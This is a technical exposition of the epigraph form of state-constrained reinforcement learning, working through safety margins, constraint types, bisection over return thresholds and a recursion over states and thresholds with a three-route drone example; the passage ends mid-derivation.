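# The epigraph form of constrained reinforcement learning, and learning reward and safety values from offline data

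## Rewards, safety constraints and value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, often the control program of a robot or vehicle, acts, receives a numerical reward, finds itself in a new situation and acts again. The goal is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires the agent to stay safe. A delivery drone, for example, should be quick but should not hit a power line. The epigraph form approaches these problems by testing one candidate level of reward after another to see whether the agent can reach it safely.

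The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ the world is in a state $x_t$, which holds everything about the past that bears on the future. For the drone that might be its position, speed and battery charge. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and the world moves on. In the simplest case the move is deterministic, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t)$; in general the state and action fix only a probability for each possible successor. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory $x_0, a_0, x_1, a_1, \dots$

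Each state carries a reward $r(x)$, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, r(x_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. When a task does end, $\gamma$ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum.

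The value function of a policy, $V^\pi(x)$, is the average return of an agent that starts in $x$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The reward value $V_r(x)$ is the highest such value that any policy attains, with safety left out of account. It obeys a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. The return from $x$ is the reward collected now plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next state, so with deterministic moves

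$$V_r(x) = r(x) + \gamma \max_a V_r\big(f(x,a)\big).$$

If transitions are random, the equation uses an average over the possible next states instead of a single next state. The recursion breaks a long problem into one-step problems, which are solved by finding the values of the last states, then of the states just before them, and so on back to the start. If $f$ is unknown, a learning algorithm can adjust an estimate of $V_r$ until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on observed transitions. Such algorithms often store an action value $Q(x,a)$, which is the return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and acting optimally afterwards. The agent can then find the best action without a model by choosing the one with the largest $Q$.

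### Safety margins and the three-route example

*EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) uses a function separate from the reward, the safety margin $\ell(x)$, to define the states that the agent must avoid. The margin is negative exactly when the state is a failure, so the failure set is $\mathcal{F} = \{x : \ell(x) < 0\}$. If a drone has to keep at least 5 metres away from power lines, its margin can be its distance in metres to the nearest line minus 5. When several requirements apply, $\ell(x)$ is the smallest of their margins, since breaking any one of them is a failure. A trajectory is as safe as its worst moment, when the margin is $\min_t \ell(x_t)$.

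Much of the control literature has both signs the other way round. So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, minimise a cost and describe the states to avoid by $h(x) > 0$. Setting the reward to minus the cost and $\ell = -h$ translates their formulas, and every maximum becomes a minimum and vice versa. (Their letter $l$ is the running cost, not a safety margin, which is an easy thing to trip over.)

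Suppose the drone is at a depot and can choose among three routes to the same end state, with $\gamma = 1$. The direct route passes one metre too close to a power line. The detour stays within the limit by half a metre. The third route is to wait at a distance until the drone's time slot is over, which earns almost no reward but keeps the drone two metres clear of the limit. Each route has one intermediate state, with the reward and margin given in the table. The start and end states have reward 0 and margin 3, so they don't affect any route's total reward or smallest margin.

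| Route | Return | Worst margin | Enters the failure set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | −1 | yes |
| Detour | 6 | 0.5 | no |
| Waiting | 1 | 2 | no |

Bellman's recursion takes two steps here. The end state is worth 0, so the three intermediate states are worth 10, 6 and 1, and the start is worth the largest of these, 10. That is the highest return, and the direct route attains it. The best worst-case margin is 2, from waiting. The highest safe return is 6, from the detour, and it is the solution of the constrained problem

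$$\max_\pi \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell(x_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t.$$

The answer is easy to see with three routes, but a real drone has far too many possible trajectories to list. Whether a state is acceptable also depends on what can still happen after it. For example, a drone that hasn't reached the line may already be flying too fast to turn away in time.

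### Three requirements that share the name "safety"

The constraint in that formula is state-wise, meaning that no state on the trajectory may be a failure. In a random environment, this must hold with probability 1. Such a constraint suits tasks in which the agent cannot recover from a single failure. So and Fan test their method on a simulated F16 fighter jet that has to settle at a low altitude without touching the ground or leaving a narrow flight corridor. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance at every instant, which in margin form is $\ell(x) = \text{dist}(x) - d_{\text{safe}}$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists planetary exploration and medical treatment as other examples.

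A chance constraint is weaker. It tolerates failure, but only with a small probability $\delta$ over the whole run:

$$\Pr\big(\ell(x_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A limit on the probability of failure over the whole run is the natural requirement when gusts of wind, noisy sensors or other people on the road make it impossible to guarantee no failures. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many robot specifications have this form, for example a cap on the probability of hitting an obstacle during an episode. Small risks at each step accumulate over a run. A failure probability of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent steps.

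An expected-cost constraint puts a budget on an average. Each state and action has a cost $c(x,a) \ge 0$, with its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, and the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_c^t \, c(x_t, a_t)\Big] \le B.$$

A constraint on an expected total suits quantities that can occasionally run high without much harm, as long as the average stays within the limit. Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the standard book on the subject, describes a single controller that must balance several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. One late packet in a computer network does little harm, but a collision may be catastrophic. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can stay within its budget in expectation while still taking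 isolated unsafe actions.

In the drone example, suppose the cost is 1 for entering the failure set and 0 otherwise. A state-wise constraint rules out the direct route, so the best return is 6. A chance constraint with $\delta = 0.05$ lets the drone fly direct on one trip in twenty, chosen at random, and take the detour on the others, for an average return of $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 6 = 6.2$. An expected-cost constraint with $B = 0.05$ permits the same policy, but only because a flight in this example can fail at most once.

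When failures can repeat, the chance constraint differs from the budget. A budget of one violation per flight on average allows a drone that strays once on every flight, and also one that strays ten times on every tenth flight and never on the rest. The first drone has a 100% probability of failure, and the second has 10%. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one failure is never larger than the expected number of failures. Keeping the expected number below $\delta$ therefore also satisfies the chance constraint, though a looser limit might have allowed a higher return.

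That guarantee holds only if the cost is undiscounted. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a failure at step 500 adds only about 0.0066 to the discounted sum, so a policy that always fails at that step would satisfy a budget of 0.01.

The three requirements are equivalent when the cost budget is zero. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relies on the fact that an episode's total cost is zero exactly when none of its states violates the constraint. Since costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that no run with positive probability contains a violation. A budget of zero therefore expresses a state-wise constraint in principle, though So and Fan warn that it can make the optimisation ill-conditioned.

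Some requirements that look like budgets are closer to state-wise constraints. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. Capping the *average* total is not enough, because a car could meet that cap and still run flat on many of its trips. The total must stay within the limit on every trip. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, calls this an almost-sure constraint, and adds an "anytime" version in which the running total must stay within the limit at every step, not just at the end. Such a requirement can be handled by making the remaining charge part of the state and using it as the safety margin. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that, with non-negative costs, a cap on a running total is equivalent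 to a limit at each time step set by the remaining budget.

The task alone does not determine whether a paper uses a state-wise or an expected-cost constraint. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses an expected cost with a threshold above zero, even though emergency collision avoidance looks like a clear case for a state-wise constraint. The terminology is not much help either. Wachi and colleagues use "state constraint" to mean a limit on the expected, discounted number of visits to unsafe states, which this report calls an expected-cost constraint.

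### Constrained MDPs, Lagrangians and offline data

A constrained MDP, or CMDP, is an MDP with one or more expected-cost constraints. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B.$$

McMahan also uses the name for problems with chance and almost-sure constraints, but the narrower sense is more common. The formulation is appealing partly because cost, like return, is a discounted sum, so the same value functions and recursions apply to both. McMahan notes that linear programming finds the best policy in polynomial time for finite problems in which the policy may randomise.

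The other common route to a solution is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \big(J_c(\pi) - B\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of cost. If reward and cost share a discount factor, then for a fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, and any standard algorithm can be used. An outer loop raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* describes finding and adjusting a suitable $\lambda$ as the key challenge of the approach.

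So far nothing fixes where the agent's experience comes from. In online learning the agent tries out actions in the world or in a simulator and sees what happens, which is awkward if the point is to avoid crashes. In offline learning it has only an offline dataset, a fixed record of transitions

$$\mathcal{D} = \{(x_t, a_t, r_t, \ell_t, x_{t+1})\},$$

each listing a state, the action taken, the reward, the safety margin and the next state. Some earlier controller or human operator produced the record by following a behaviour policy that the learner does not know, and the learner cannot go back and try anything else. Training itself therefore endangers nobody, as Wachi and colleagues observe, though the learner has to judge actions that the record may barely cover.

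Their survey lists six offline methods for constrained problems. Five limit the expected total cost and the sixth limits the expected cost at each time step, so none enforces a state-wise constraint. Tayal and colleagues address the state-wise case, in which the agent must maximize return without ever failing and can learn only from $\mathcal{D}$.

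## The epigraph form and the highest safe return

Each test in the epigraph form takes a return threshold $z$ and checks whether any safe policy has a return of at least $z$. The highest safe return is the largest $z$ that passes.

The epigraph form takes its name from geometry, where the epigraph of a function $f$ is the set of points on or above its graph, $\{(x,z) : z \ge f(x)\}$. The lowest value of $z$ in this set at a given $x$ is $f(x)$, so minimising $f(x)$ gives the same answer as minimising a new variable $z$ subject to $f(x) \le z$. The old objective becomes one more constraint, and the new objective is the single number $z$. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe this standard step in *Convex Optimization* (2004), but it doesn't depend on convexity.

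When the goal is to maximise a reward, the constraint becomes $f(x) \ge z$, and the points $(x, z)$ that satisfy it lie on or below the graph of $f$. This set is strictly a hypograph, but papers on the method use "epigraph" for both.

### From a constrained problem to a threshold test

Fix a starting state $x$ and suppose that moves are deterministic. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ from $x$, and let $S(\pi) = \min_t \ell(x_t)$ be the worst margin on its trajectory. In this notation the constrained problem is

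$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\pi) \ge 0.$$

The textbook step brings in the threshold:

$$\max_{\pi,\, z} \; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge z, \quad S(\pi) \ge 0.$$

For any safe policy $\pi$, the largest $z$ that satisfies the constraints is its return $J(\pi)$. So the largest $z$ over all safe policies is the highest safe return, as before.

Two numbers are both at least zero exactly when the smaller one is. The two constraints therefore merge into one:

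$$\max_{\pi,\, z} \; z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min\{J(\pi) - z,\; S(\pi)\} \ge 0.$$

The policy now appears only in the constraint. A threshold passes if at least one policy satisfies the constraint, and to check this it is enough to look at the policy that makes the left-hand side largest. This gives

$$z^*(x) = \max\{z : \hat V(x,z) \ge 0\}, \qquad \hat V(x,z) = \max_\pi \min\{J(\pi) - z,\; S(\pi)\}.$$

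The function $\hat V(x,z)$ is the epigraph value, and $z^*(x)$ is the performance envelope, the highest safe return from $x$. Tayal and colleagues derive the same formula for rewards, and So and Fan derive it for costs.

Computing $\hat V$ for one threshold is the inner problem, and searching over thresholds is the outer problem. The inner problem has no constraint, so it allows unsafe policies, but an unsafe policy's score, $\min\{J(\pi) - z, S(\pi)\}$, is at most its negative margin $S(\pi)$, however large its return. At $z = z^*(x)$ the best score is at least zero, so any policy that attains it is safe, has a return of at least $z^*(x)$, and therefore solves the original problem.

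### Maxima that no policy attains, and states with no safe policy

The last step of the derivation works only if some policy attains the maximum in $\hat V$. Suppose the drone also had infinitely many routes with a return of 10 and worst margins of −0.1, −0.01, −0.001 and so on. All of these routes are unsafe, so the highest safe return is still 6. At $z = 8$, their scores equal their worst margins, which approach 0. The supremum (least upper bound) of the scores is therefore 0, even though no route has that score. If $\hat V$ used a supremum instead of a maximum, the formula would accept $z = 8$ and every other threshold up to 10.

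Tayal and colleagues write a supremum, and they go from "a policy exists" to "the supremum is at least zero" without stating a condition. So and Fan assume that an optimal solution exists. For the formula to hold, some policy has to attain the *inner* maximum. An optimal solution to the constrained problem isn't enough, since the example has one (the detour) and the formula still gives 10.

In continuous time, *A general Hamilton-Jacobi framework for nonlinear state-constrained control problems* (Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani, 2013) uses a convexity assumption to guarantee that some control attains the optimum. If a boat can head left or right from some point, it must also be able to take any course in between, at the correspondingly averaged cost. A boat that can only steer hard left or hard right violates this assumption. It can follow a straight line more and more closely by zigzagging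 faster, but it can never travel exactly straight. With finitely many actions, bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$, some sequence of actions always attains the maximum, so the problem arises mainly with continuous actions.

Requiring the supremum to be *greater* than zero avoids the problem, because some policy must then have a positive score, even if no policy attains the supremum. However, this stricter test rejects policies that exactly meet the safety limit.

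If no policy is safe from $x$, then $S(\pi) < 0$ for every policy and $\hat V(x,z)$ is negative at every threshold. The highest safe return is then $-\infty$ by convention. Altarovici and colleagues use $+\infty$ because they minimise a cost. If the drone had only the direct route, $\hat V$ would be −1 for every $z$ up to 11 and lower for larger $z$. Lowering the threshold can't raise $\hat V$ above the safety value $V_s(x)$, the best worst-case margin that any policy achieves. One test at a sufficiently low threshold therefore shows whether a safe policy exists.

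An agent in such a state must still act. Tayal and colleagues set $z^*$ to the bottom of their search range so that the agent tries to recover safety.

### Why bisection finds the answer

The outer problem is easy because $\hat V$ never rises with $z$. Take two thresholds $z_1 < z_2$. For every policy, $J(\pi) - z_2$ is smaller than $J(\pi) - z_1$, while $S(\pi)$ is the same in both cases. Hence

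$$\min\{J(\pi) - z_2,\; S(\pi)\} \;\le\; \min\{J(\pi) - z_1,\; S(\pi)\}.$$

Since this holds for every policy, it also holds for the best scores, so $\hat V(x,z_2) \le \hat V(x,z_1)$. No policy's score falls by more than $z_2 - z_1$, so $\hat V$ doesn't either, which makes it continuous in $z$.

If a threshold passes, every lower one passes too, so $z^*$ is the single boundary between the thresholds that pass and those that fail. Bisection finds it by starting with one threshold that passes and one that fails, testing the midpoint, and keeping the half that contains the boundary. For the drone, 0 passes and 16 fails. The midpoint 8 fails, then 4 passes, 6 passes (with a value of exactly 0), 7 fails and 6.5 fails. This places $z^*$ between 6 and 6.5, and each further test halves the gap.

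If every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, an infinite-horizon discounted return lies between $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the starting range. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the range is 0 to 100, and 20 tests narrow it to a width of about 0.0001. Bisection reaches almost machine precision within tens of iterations, according to So and Fan.

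The search must find the *largest* threshold that passes, not just any zero of $\hat V$. If the detour ran exactly along the safety limit, with a worst margin of 0, $\hat V$ would be 0 for every $z$ from 1 to 6. A root-finder that stopped at 2 would then badly underestimate the drone's highest safe return.

Bisection also depends on solving the inner problem correctly. A neural network's estimate of $\hat V$ may rise with $z$ in places. Tayal and colleagues treat this as approximation error and found bisection stable in all their tasks. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) also used bisection as the outer loop in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, but later withdrew their guarantee of a near-optimal policy because the inner search can get stuck in a local optimum.

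### Thresholds that are too low or too high

The direct route has return $J = 10$ and worst margin $S = -1$, the detour has $J = 6$ and $S = 0.5$, and waiting has $J = 1$ and $S = 2$. The table shows each route's score in the inner problem, $\min\{J - z, S\}$, at several thresholds $z$.

| Threshold $z$ | Direct | Detour | Waiting | $\hat V$ | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | waiting |
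| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | waiting |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | waiting or detour |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | detour |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −5 | 0 | detour |
| 6.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 | detour |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −6 | −1 | detour or direct |
| 8 | −1 | −2 | −7 | −1 | direct |
| 12 | −2 | −6 | −11 | −2 | direct |

Waiting is best below 0.5, the detour between 0.5 and 7, and the direct route above 7. The value crosses zero at 6, which is the highest safe return.

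If the threshold is too low, the drone acts too cautiously. At $z = 0$, waiting exceeds the threshold by 1 and has a wide safety margin, so its score is 1. The detour exceeds the threshold by 6 but has a margin of only 0.5. Its score is 0.5 because the score is the smaller of the two numbers. The drone therefore waits, despite the detour's higher return.

A threshold that is too high can make the drone unsafe. At $z = 8$, no route is both safe and able to reach the required return, so the best score goes to the route with the smallest shortfall. This is the direct route, which reaches the required return but breaks the safety limit by 1, while the detour falls 2 short of the return.

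Any policy that reaches a threshold above the optimum violates safety, but the best policy in the inner problem may fall short of the threshold instead. At thresholds between 6 and 7, for example, the drone still takes the detour and stays safe. Tayal and colleagues' claim that thresholds above the optimum necessarily lead to safety violations is therefore too strong.

So and Fan saw a similar pattern with their simulated F16. Their cost budgets of 0 and 1.8 correspond to return thresholds of 0 and −1.8. Since costs are never negative, 0 is the most demanding threshold any policy could meet.

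| Return threshold | Stayed safe | Settled at the target altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| −1.8 everywhere | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| $z^*(x)$, estimated for each state | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The percentages are shares of random starting states, and staying safe may have been impossible from some of them. With the lenient threshold, the jet was safest but hardly ever settled. With the estimated $z^*$, it settled most often. Its safety rate was slightly lower than with the lenient threshold, which So and Fan attribute to small errors in the network that estimates $z^*$.

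The points at which the drone switches routes also depend on the units of the margin. Multiplying $\ell$ by a positive number $c$ doesn't change which routes are safe, so the same thresholds pass and $z^*$ is still 6. But the switch from waiting to the detour moves to $z = 1 - c/2$, and the switch from the detour to the direct route moves to $z = 6 + c$. In centimetres ($c = 100$), the detour is best from −49 to 106. In kilometres ($c = 0.001$), it is best only from 0.9995 to 6.001. The exact $z^*$ selects the detour at any scale, but in kilometres an estimate that is 0.01 too high would send the drone past the power line on the direct route.

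Altarovici and colleagues prove a more general version of the result for $z^*$. Any two suitably smooth functions that describe the same set of safe states give the same set of passing thresholds, even if one isn't a multiple of the other. Tayal and colleagues use this freedom in some benchmark tasks, where the simulator reports only whether a violation has occurred, by setting the margin to 25 in safe states and −1 in unsafe ones. With that margin, waiting would never score higher than the detour, since both routes would have the same worst margin. But such a margin gives no warning as the agent approaches a failure.

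### Origins in optimal control

The method grew out of a difficulty with constraints in continuous time. There, Bellman's recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which links the value function's rate of change over time to its slope in each state variable. Without state constraints, and under standard smoothness assumptions, the value function is the equation's only continuous solution. (The solution may have kinks, so mathematicians use a generalised notion called a viscosity solution.)

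State constraints can break this. The highest safe return may jump between neighbouring states, for example between a drone that can barely make a tight turn onto the detour and a slightly faster one that can't and has to wait. The equation can also have several solutions, because it doesn't determine what happens at the edge of the safe set.

Halil Mete Soner dealt with the problem in *Optimal Control with State-Space Constraint I* (1986) by treating the boundary separately and adding a condition on the motion there. At every boundary point, some action must move the state back into the safe set. Zidani (2017), in *Value Function and Optimal Trajectories for some State Constrained Control Problems*, writes this "inward pointing" condition as

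$$\min_a f(x,a) \cdot \eta(x) < -\beta \quad \text{for every boundary point } x,$$

where $f(x,a)$ is now the velocity of the state, $\eta(x)$ is the direction pointing straight out of the safe set, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Under this condition every safe state has a safe continuation, and the value function has no jumps. Zidani adds that, from states inside the boundary, the epigraph value is then zero only at the highest safe return, which rules out the flat stretches that could mislead a root-finder.

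Many systems don't meet the condition. A drone at the 5-metre limit that is flying towards the power line gets closer whatever it does, because thrust changes its speed first and its position only later. Altarovici and colleagues give the example of a boat in a canal with obstacles, where the midstream current runs at twice the boat's top speed. On the upstream side of an obstacle, no steering can stop the boat from drifting into it.

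Their solution was to compute the epigraph instead of the value function itself. The function $\hat V$ comes from a problem without state constraints, so it has no jumps even where the highest safe return does. For a task that ends at time $T$ with a final reward $\varphi$, and with their signs changed from costs to rewards, $\hat V(t,x,z)$ is the only continuous viscosity solution of

$$\min\Big\{\partial_t \hat V + \max_a\big[f(x,a)\cdot\nabla_x \hat V - r(x,a)\,\partial_z \hat V\big],\;\; \ell(x) - \hat V\Big\} = 0,$$

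with $\hat V(T,x,z) = \min\{\varphi(x) - z,\, \ell(x)\}$ at the end. The second term inside the outer minimum keeps $\hat V$ from exceeding the current margin. The first describes how the value changes as the state moves and the threshold falls by the reward already collected. This result needs the convexity assumption and some smoothness, but no condition at the boundary. So and Fan later carried the construction over to discrete time steps with an infinite horizon, where it takes the form of a recursion over states and thresholds.

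The technique of comparing an objective with a threshold inside a minimum or maximum is older than its use in control. Zidani traces it to Mifflin's 1977 work on ordinary optimisation problems, where it is called an "improvement function".

The drawback of removing Soner's condition is an extra dimension, since $\hat V$ depends on $z$ as well as on the state. In the boat example, the state is a position in the canal, so a grid over the state alone with 70 points per axis would have 4,900 points. With $z$ included, Altarovici and colleagues needed $70^3 = 343{,}000$. They point out that only the surface where $\hat V = 0$ matters. A solver that works only near that surface needs little more computation than one without the extra dimension.

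That removes most of the storage needed for $z$, but not the storage needed for the state itself. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs $70^6$ grid points, about 118 billion, even without $z$. At 8 bytes per value, that is nearly a terabyte, and a full grid over $z$ would take about 66 terabytes. The F16 has 17 state variables, and $70^{17}$ is more than $10^{31}$, so the grid would still be far too large after any saving on a single dimension. So and Fan put the practical limit for grid solvers at about five continuous state variables, so they use neural networks to approximate $\hat V$.

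## A recursion over states and return thresholds

Computing $\hat V(x,z)$ directly from its definition would mean comparing every possible trajectory. The ordinary Bellman equation doesn't help, as So and Fan point out, because the score combines a sum with a worst case. But the sum and the worst case can each be split into the first step and the rest of the trajectory, so $\hat V$ has its own recursion.

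### Splitting off the first step

Start with $\gamma = 1$ and deterministic moves. From $x$ the agent moves to $x' = f(x,a)$. Let $J'$ and $S'$ be the return and the worst margin of the trajectory from $x'$ onwards. Then

$$J = r(x) + J', \qquad S = \min\{\ell(x),\, S'\}.$$

The amount by which the return exceeds the threshold is therefore

$$J - z = J' - z', \qquad z' = z - r(x),$$

and the score of the whole trajectory is

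$$\min\{J - z,\, S\} = \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \min\{J' - z',\, S'\}\big\}.$$

The inner minimum is the score of the remaining trajectory at the new threshold $z'$. The current margin $\ell(x)$ is the same whatever the agent does next, so only the inner minimum needs maximising. The agent chooses an action and then continues as well as possible, which gives the undiscounted recursion

$$\hat V(x,z) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \max_a \hat V(x', z')\big\}, \qquad z' = z - r(x).$$

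So and Fan derive it for costs, where $z$ is a budget that shrinks as the agent incurs costs. With rewards, $z$ is the return the agent must reach, and $z'$ is the return it still needs. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, prove the version for a fixed policy, which has no maximum over actions. All of these versions require each action to lead to a single known next state, so random transitions need separate treatment.

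With a discount factor, $J = r(x) + \gamma J'$, and the same rearrangement gives

$$J - z = \gamma\,(J' - z'), \qquad z' = \frac{z - r(x)}{\gamma}.$$

Now there is a snag. The return part of the remaining score has a factor $\gamma$ in front and the safety part $S'$ does not, so the factor won't come out of the minimum. The remedy is to discount the margins too, and let the worst margin be the smallest value of $\gamma^s \ell(x_s)$ over all steps $s$. Then $S = \min\{\ell(x), \gamma S'\}$, both parts carry the same factor, and

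$$\hat V(x,z) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\; \gamma \max_a \hat V(x', z')\big\}, \qquad z' = \frac{z - r(x)}{\gamma}.$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive number does not change its sign, so a trajectory's worst discounted margin is still at least zero exactly when the trajectory never fails.

So and Fan's main text mentions a discount only on the costs, but the derivation in their appendix also discounts the constraint, as it must. They used $\gamma = 0.97$ in all their experiments because infinite total costs would disrupt neural network training.

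Dividing by $\gamma$ raises the threshold to offset the discounting of later rewards. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the only reward is 10, two steps from now. The agent starts with a threshold of 8.1, the reward's discounted value. It earns nothing at the first two states, so the threshold rises to 9 and then to 10. The reward of 10 then meets the threshold exactly and reduces it to 0.

Rewards can also be negative. In the boat task that Tayal and colleagues use, the reward at each step is minus one tenth of the distance to the goal, so every step spent away from the goal raises the threshold. If the reward also depends on the action, the update uses $r(x,a)$ instead of $r(x)$, and nothing else changes.

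### Why the threshold belongs to the state

Two drones are at the depot of the three-route example, with $\gamma = 1$. Both started with a threshold of 5. One has already earned 5 on an earlier delivery and the other has earned nothing, so their remaining thresholds are 0 and 5. Waiting is best at a threshold of 0 and the detour is best at 5, so the drones should take different routes. But a policy that depends only on the state would send them the same way, because they are in the same state.

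The pair $(x,z)$ can serve as the state of an MDP, though, because the next threshold depends only on the current state and the current threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the value at step $k$ equals the value of a new problem that starts at $x_k$ with threshold $z_k$, so the agent doesn't need to remember its original threshold or how it reached $x_k$.

The inner problem's policy is therefore a function $\pi(x,z)$. Once the outer problem is solved, the final controller needs only the state, because $z^*(x)$ is itself a function of the state. If some policy is safe from $x$, the highest safe return obeys

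$$z^*(x) = r(x) + \gamma \max_a z^*(x'),$$

where a next state without any safe policy counts as $-\infty$. Rearranged for the best next state, this says $z^*(x') = (z^*(x) - r(x))/\gamma$, which is the threshold update. So an agent that starts at $z^*$ and acts optimally can either carry its threshold forward or look up $z^*$ afresh at every state, and the two agree.

They agree only if $z^*$ is exact. Each division by $\gamma$ also enlarges any error in the threshold. At $\gamma = 0.97$, an error grows about 21-fold in 100 steps, so a threshold that starts 0.1 too high ends up 2.1 too high. The controller in So and Fan, $\pi(x, z^*(x))$, looks up the threshold again at each step, and its errors don't build up in this way.

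The growth of the threshold does have one use, which is to stop the drone from putting off a reward forever. Suppose a parcel worth 10 sits in a safe place and the drone can collect it at any time. With $\gamma = 1$, hovering for a step changes neither the state nor the threshold. At a threshold of 10, hovering and collecting have the same value, so a drone that breaks the tie in favour of hovering will hover forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one step of hovering raises the threshold from 10 to 11.1, which is more than the parcel is worth, so the drone collects it immediately.

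### The three routes, worked backwards

A backward calculation needs somewhere to start. When the drone has collected all its reward, the remaining return is 0 and the score is

$$\hat V(x,z) = \min\{\ell(x),\, -z\}.$$

This end condition is at least zero only if the state is safe and the quota has been met. The end state in the example has margin 3, so its value is $\min\{3, -z\}$.

One step earlier, the drone is at one of the three intermediate states. The direct route has reward 10 and margin −1 there, so its value is

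$$\min\big\{-1,\; \min\{3,\, -(z - 10)\}\big\} = \min\{-1,\; 10 - z\}.$$

The same calculation gives $\min\{0.5,\, 6 - z\}$ for the detour and $\min\{2,\, 1 - z\}$ for waiting. The table shows the calculation for two thresholds.

| Threshold at the start | Route | Threshold at the end | Value at the end | Value at the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct | −7 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Detour | −3 | 3 | 0.5 |
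| 3 | Waiting | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | Direct | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | Detour | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 8 | Waiting | 7 | −7 | −7 |

The depot has reward 0, so the threshold carries over unchanged to the next state, and the depot's margin of 3 is too large to affect its value. That value is the largest entry in the last column, which is 0.5 at a threshold of 3 (detour) and −1 at a threshold of 8 (direct). These values match the scores found earlier by listing whole routes.

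With a threshold of 3, the direct route has exceeded its quota by 7 when it reaches the end state, where the value is at its maximum. One step earlier, the margin of −1 overrides that value.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the intermediate formulas happen to stay the same, because the end state's margin is still too large to matter. The last step back to the depot gives

$$\hat V(x_0,z) = \max\big\{\min\{-0.9,\, 9 - z\},\; \min\{0.45,\, 5.4 - z\},\; \min\{1.8,\, 0.9 - z\}\big\}.$$

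The highest safe return is now 5.4, which is the detour's 6 discounted by one step.

### What the recursion leaves undetermined

The calculation worked because the end condition said what an unmet quota is worth. Suppose instead that the task never ends, and the drone hovers at the end state forever with reward 0 and margin 3. With $\gamma = 1$, the recursion for that state reads

$$\hat V(x,z) = \min\{3,\, \hat V(x,z)\}.$$

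Any number up to 3 satisfies this, at any threshold.

Discounting narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. The recursion becomes $\hat V(x,z) = \min\{3,\, \gamma \hat V(x, z/\gamma)\}$. The correct value follows from the definition: the return is 0, and the discounted margins $3, 3\gamma, 3\gamma^2, \dots$ shrink towards 0, so the score is $\min\{-z,\, 0\}$. To check it, substitute $\min\{-\kappa z,\, 0\}$ for some constant $\kappa \ge 0$:

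$$\min\big\{3,\; \gamma \min\{-\kappa z/\gamma,\, 0\}\big\} = \min\{-\kappa z,\, 0\}.$$

The recursion holds for $\kappa = 1$, as it should, but it also holds for every other $\kappa$, including zero. If $\kappa = 0$, the value is 0 at every threshold, so every threshold passes, and a drone with no reward left to collect appears able to earn any amount.

The same thing happens in general. For bounded margins, define

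$$V_\kappa(x,z) = \max_\pi \min\big\{\kappa\,(J - z),\; \inf_s \gamma^s \ell(x_s)\big\}.$$

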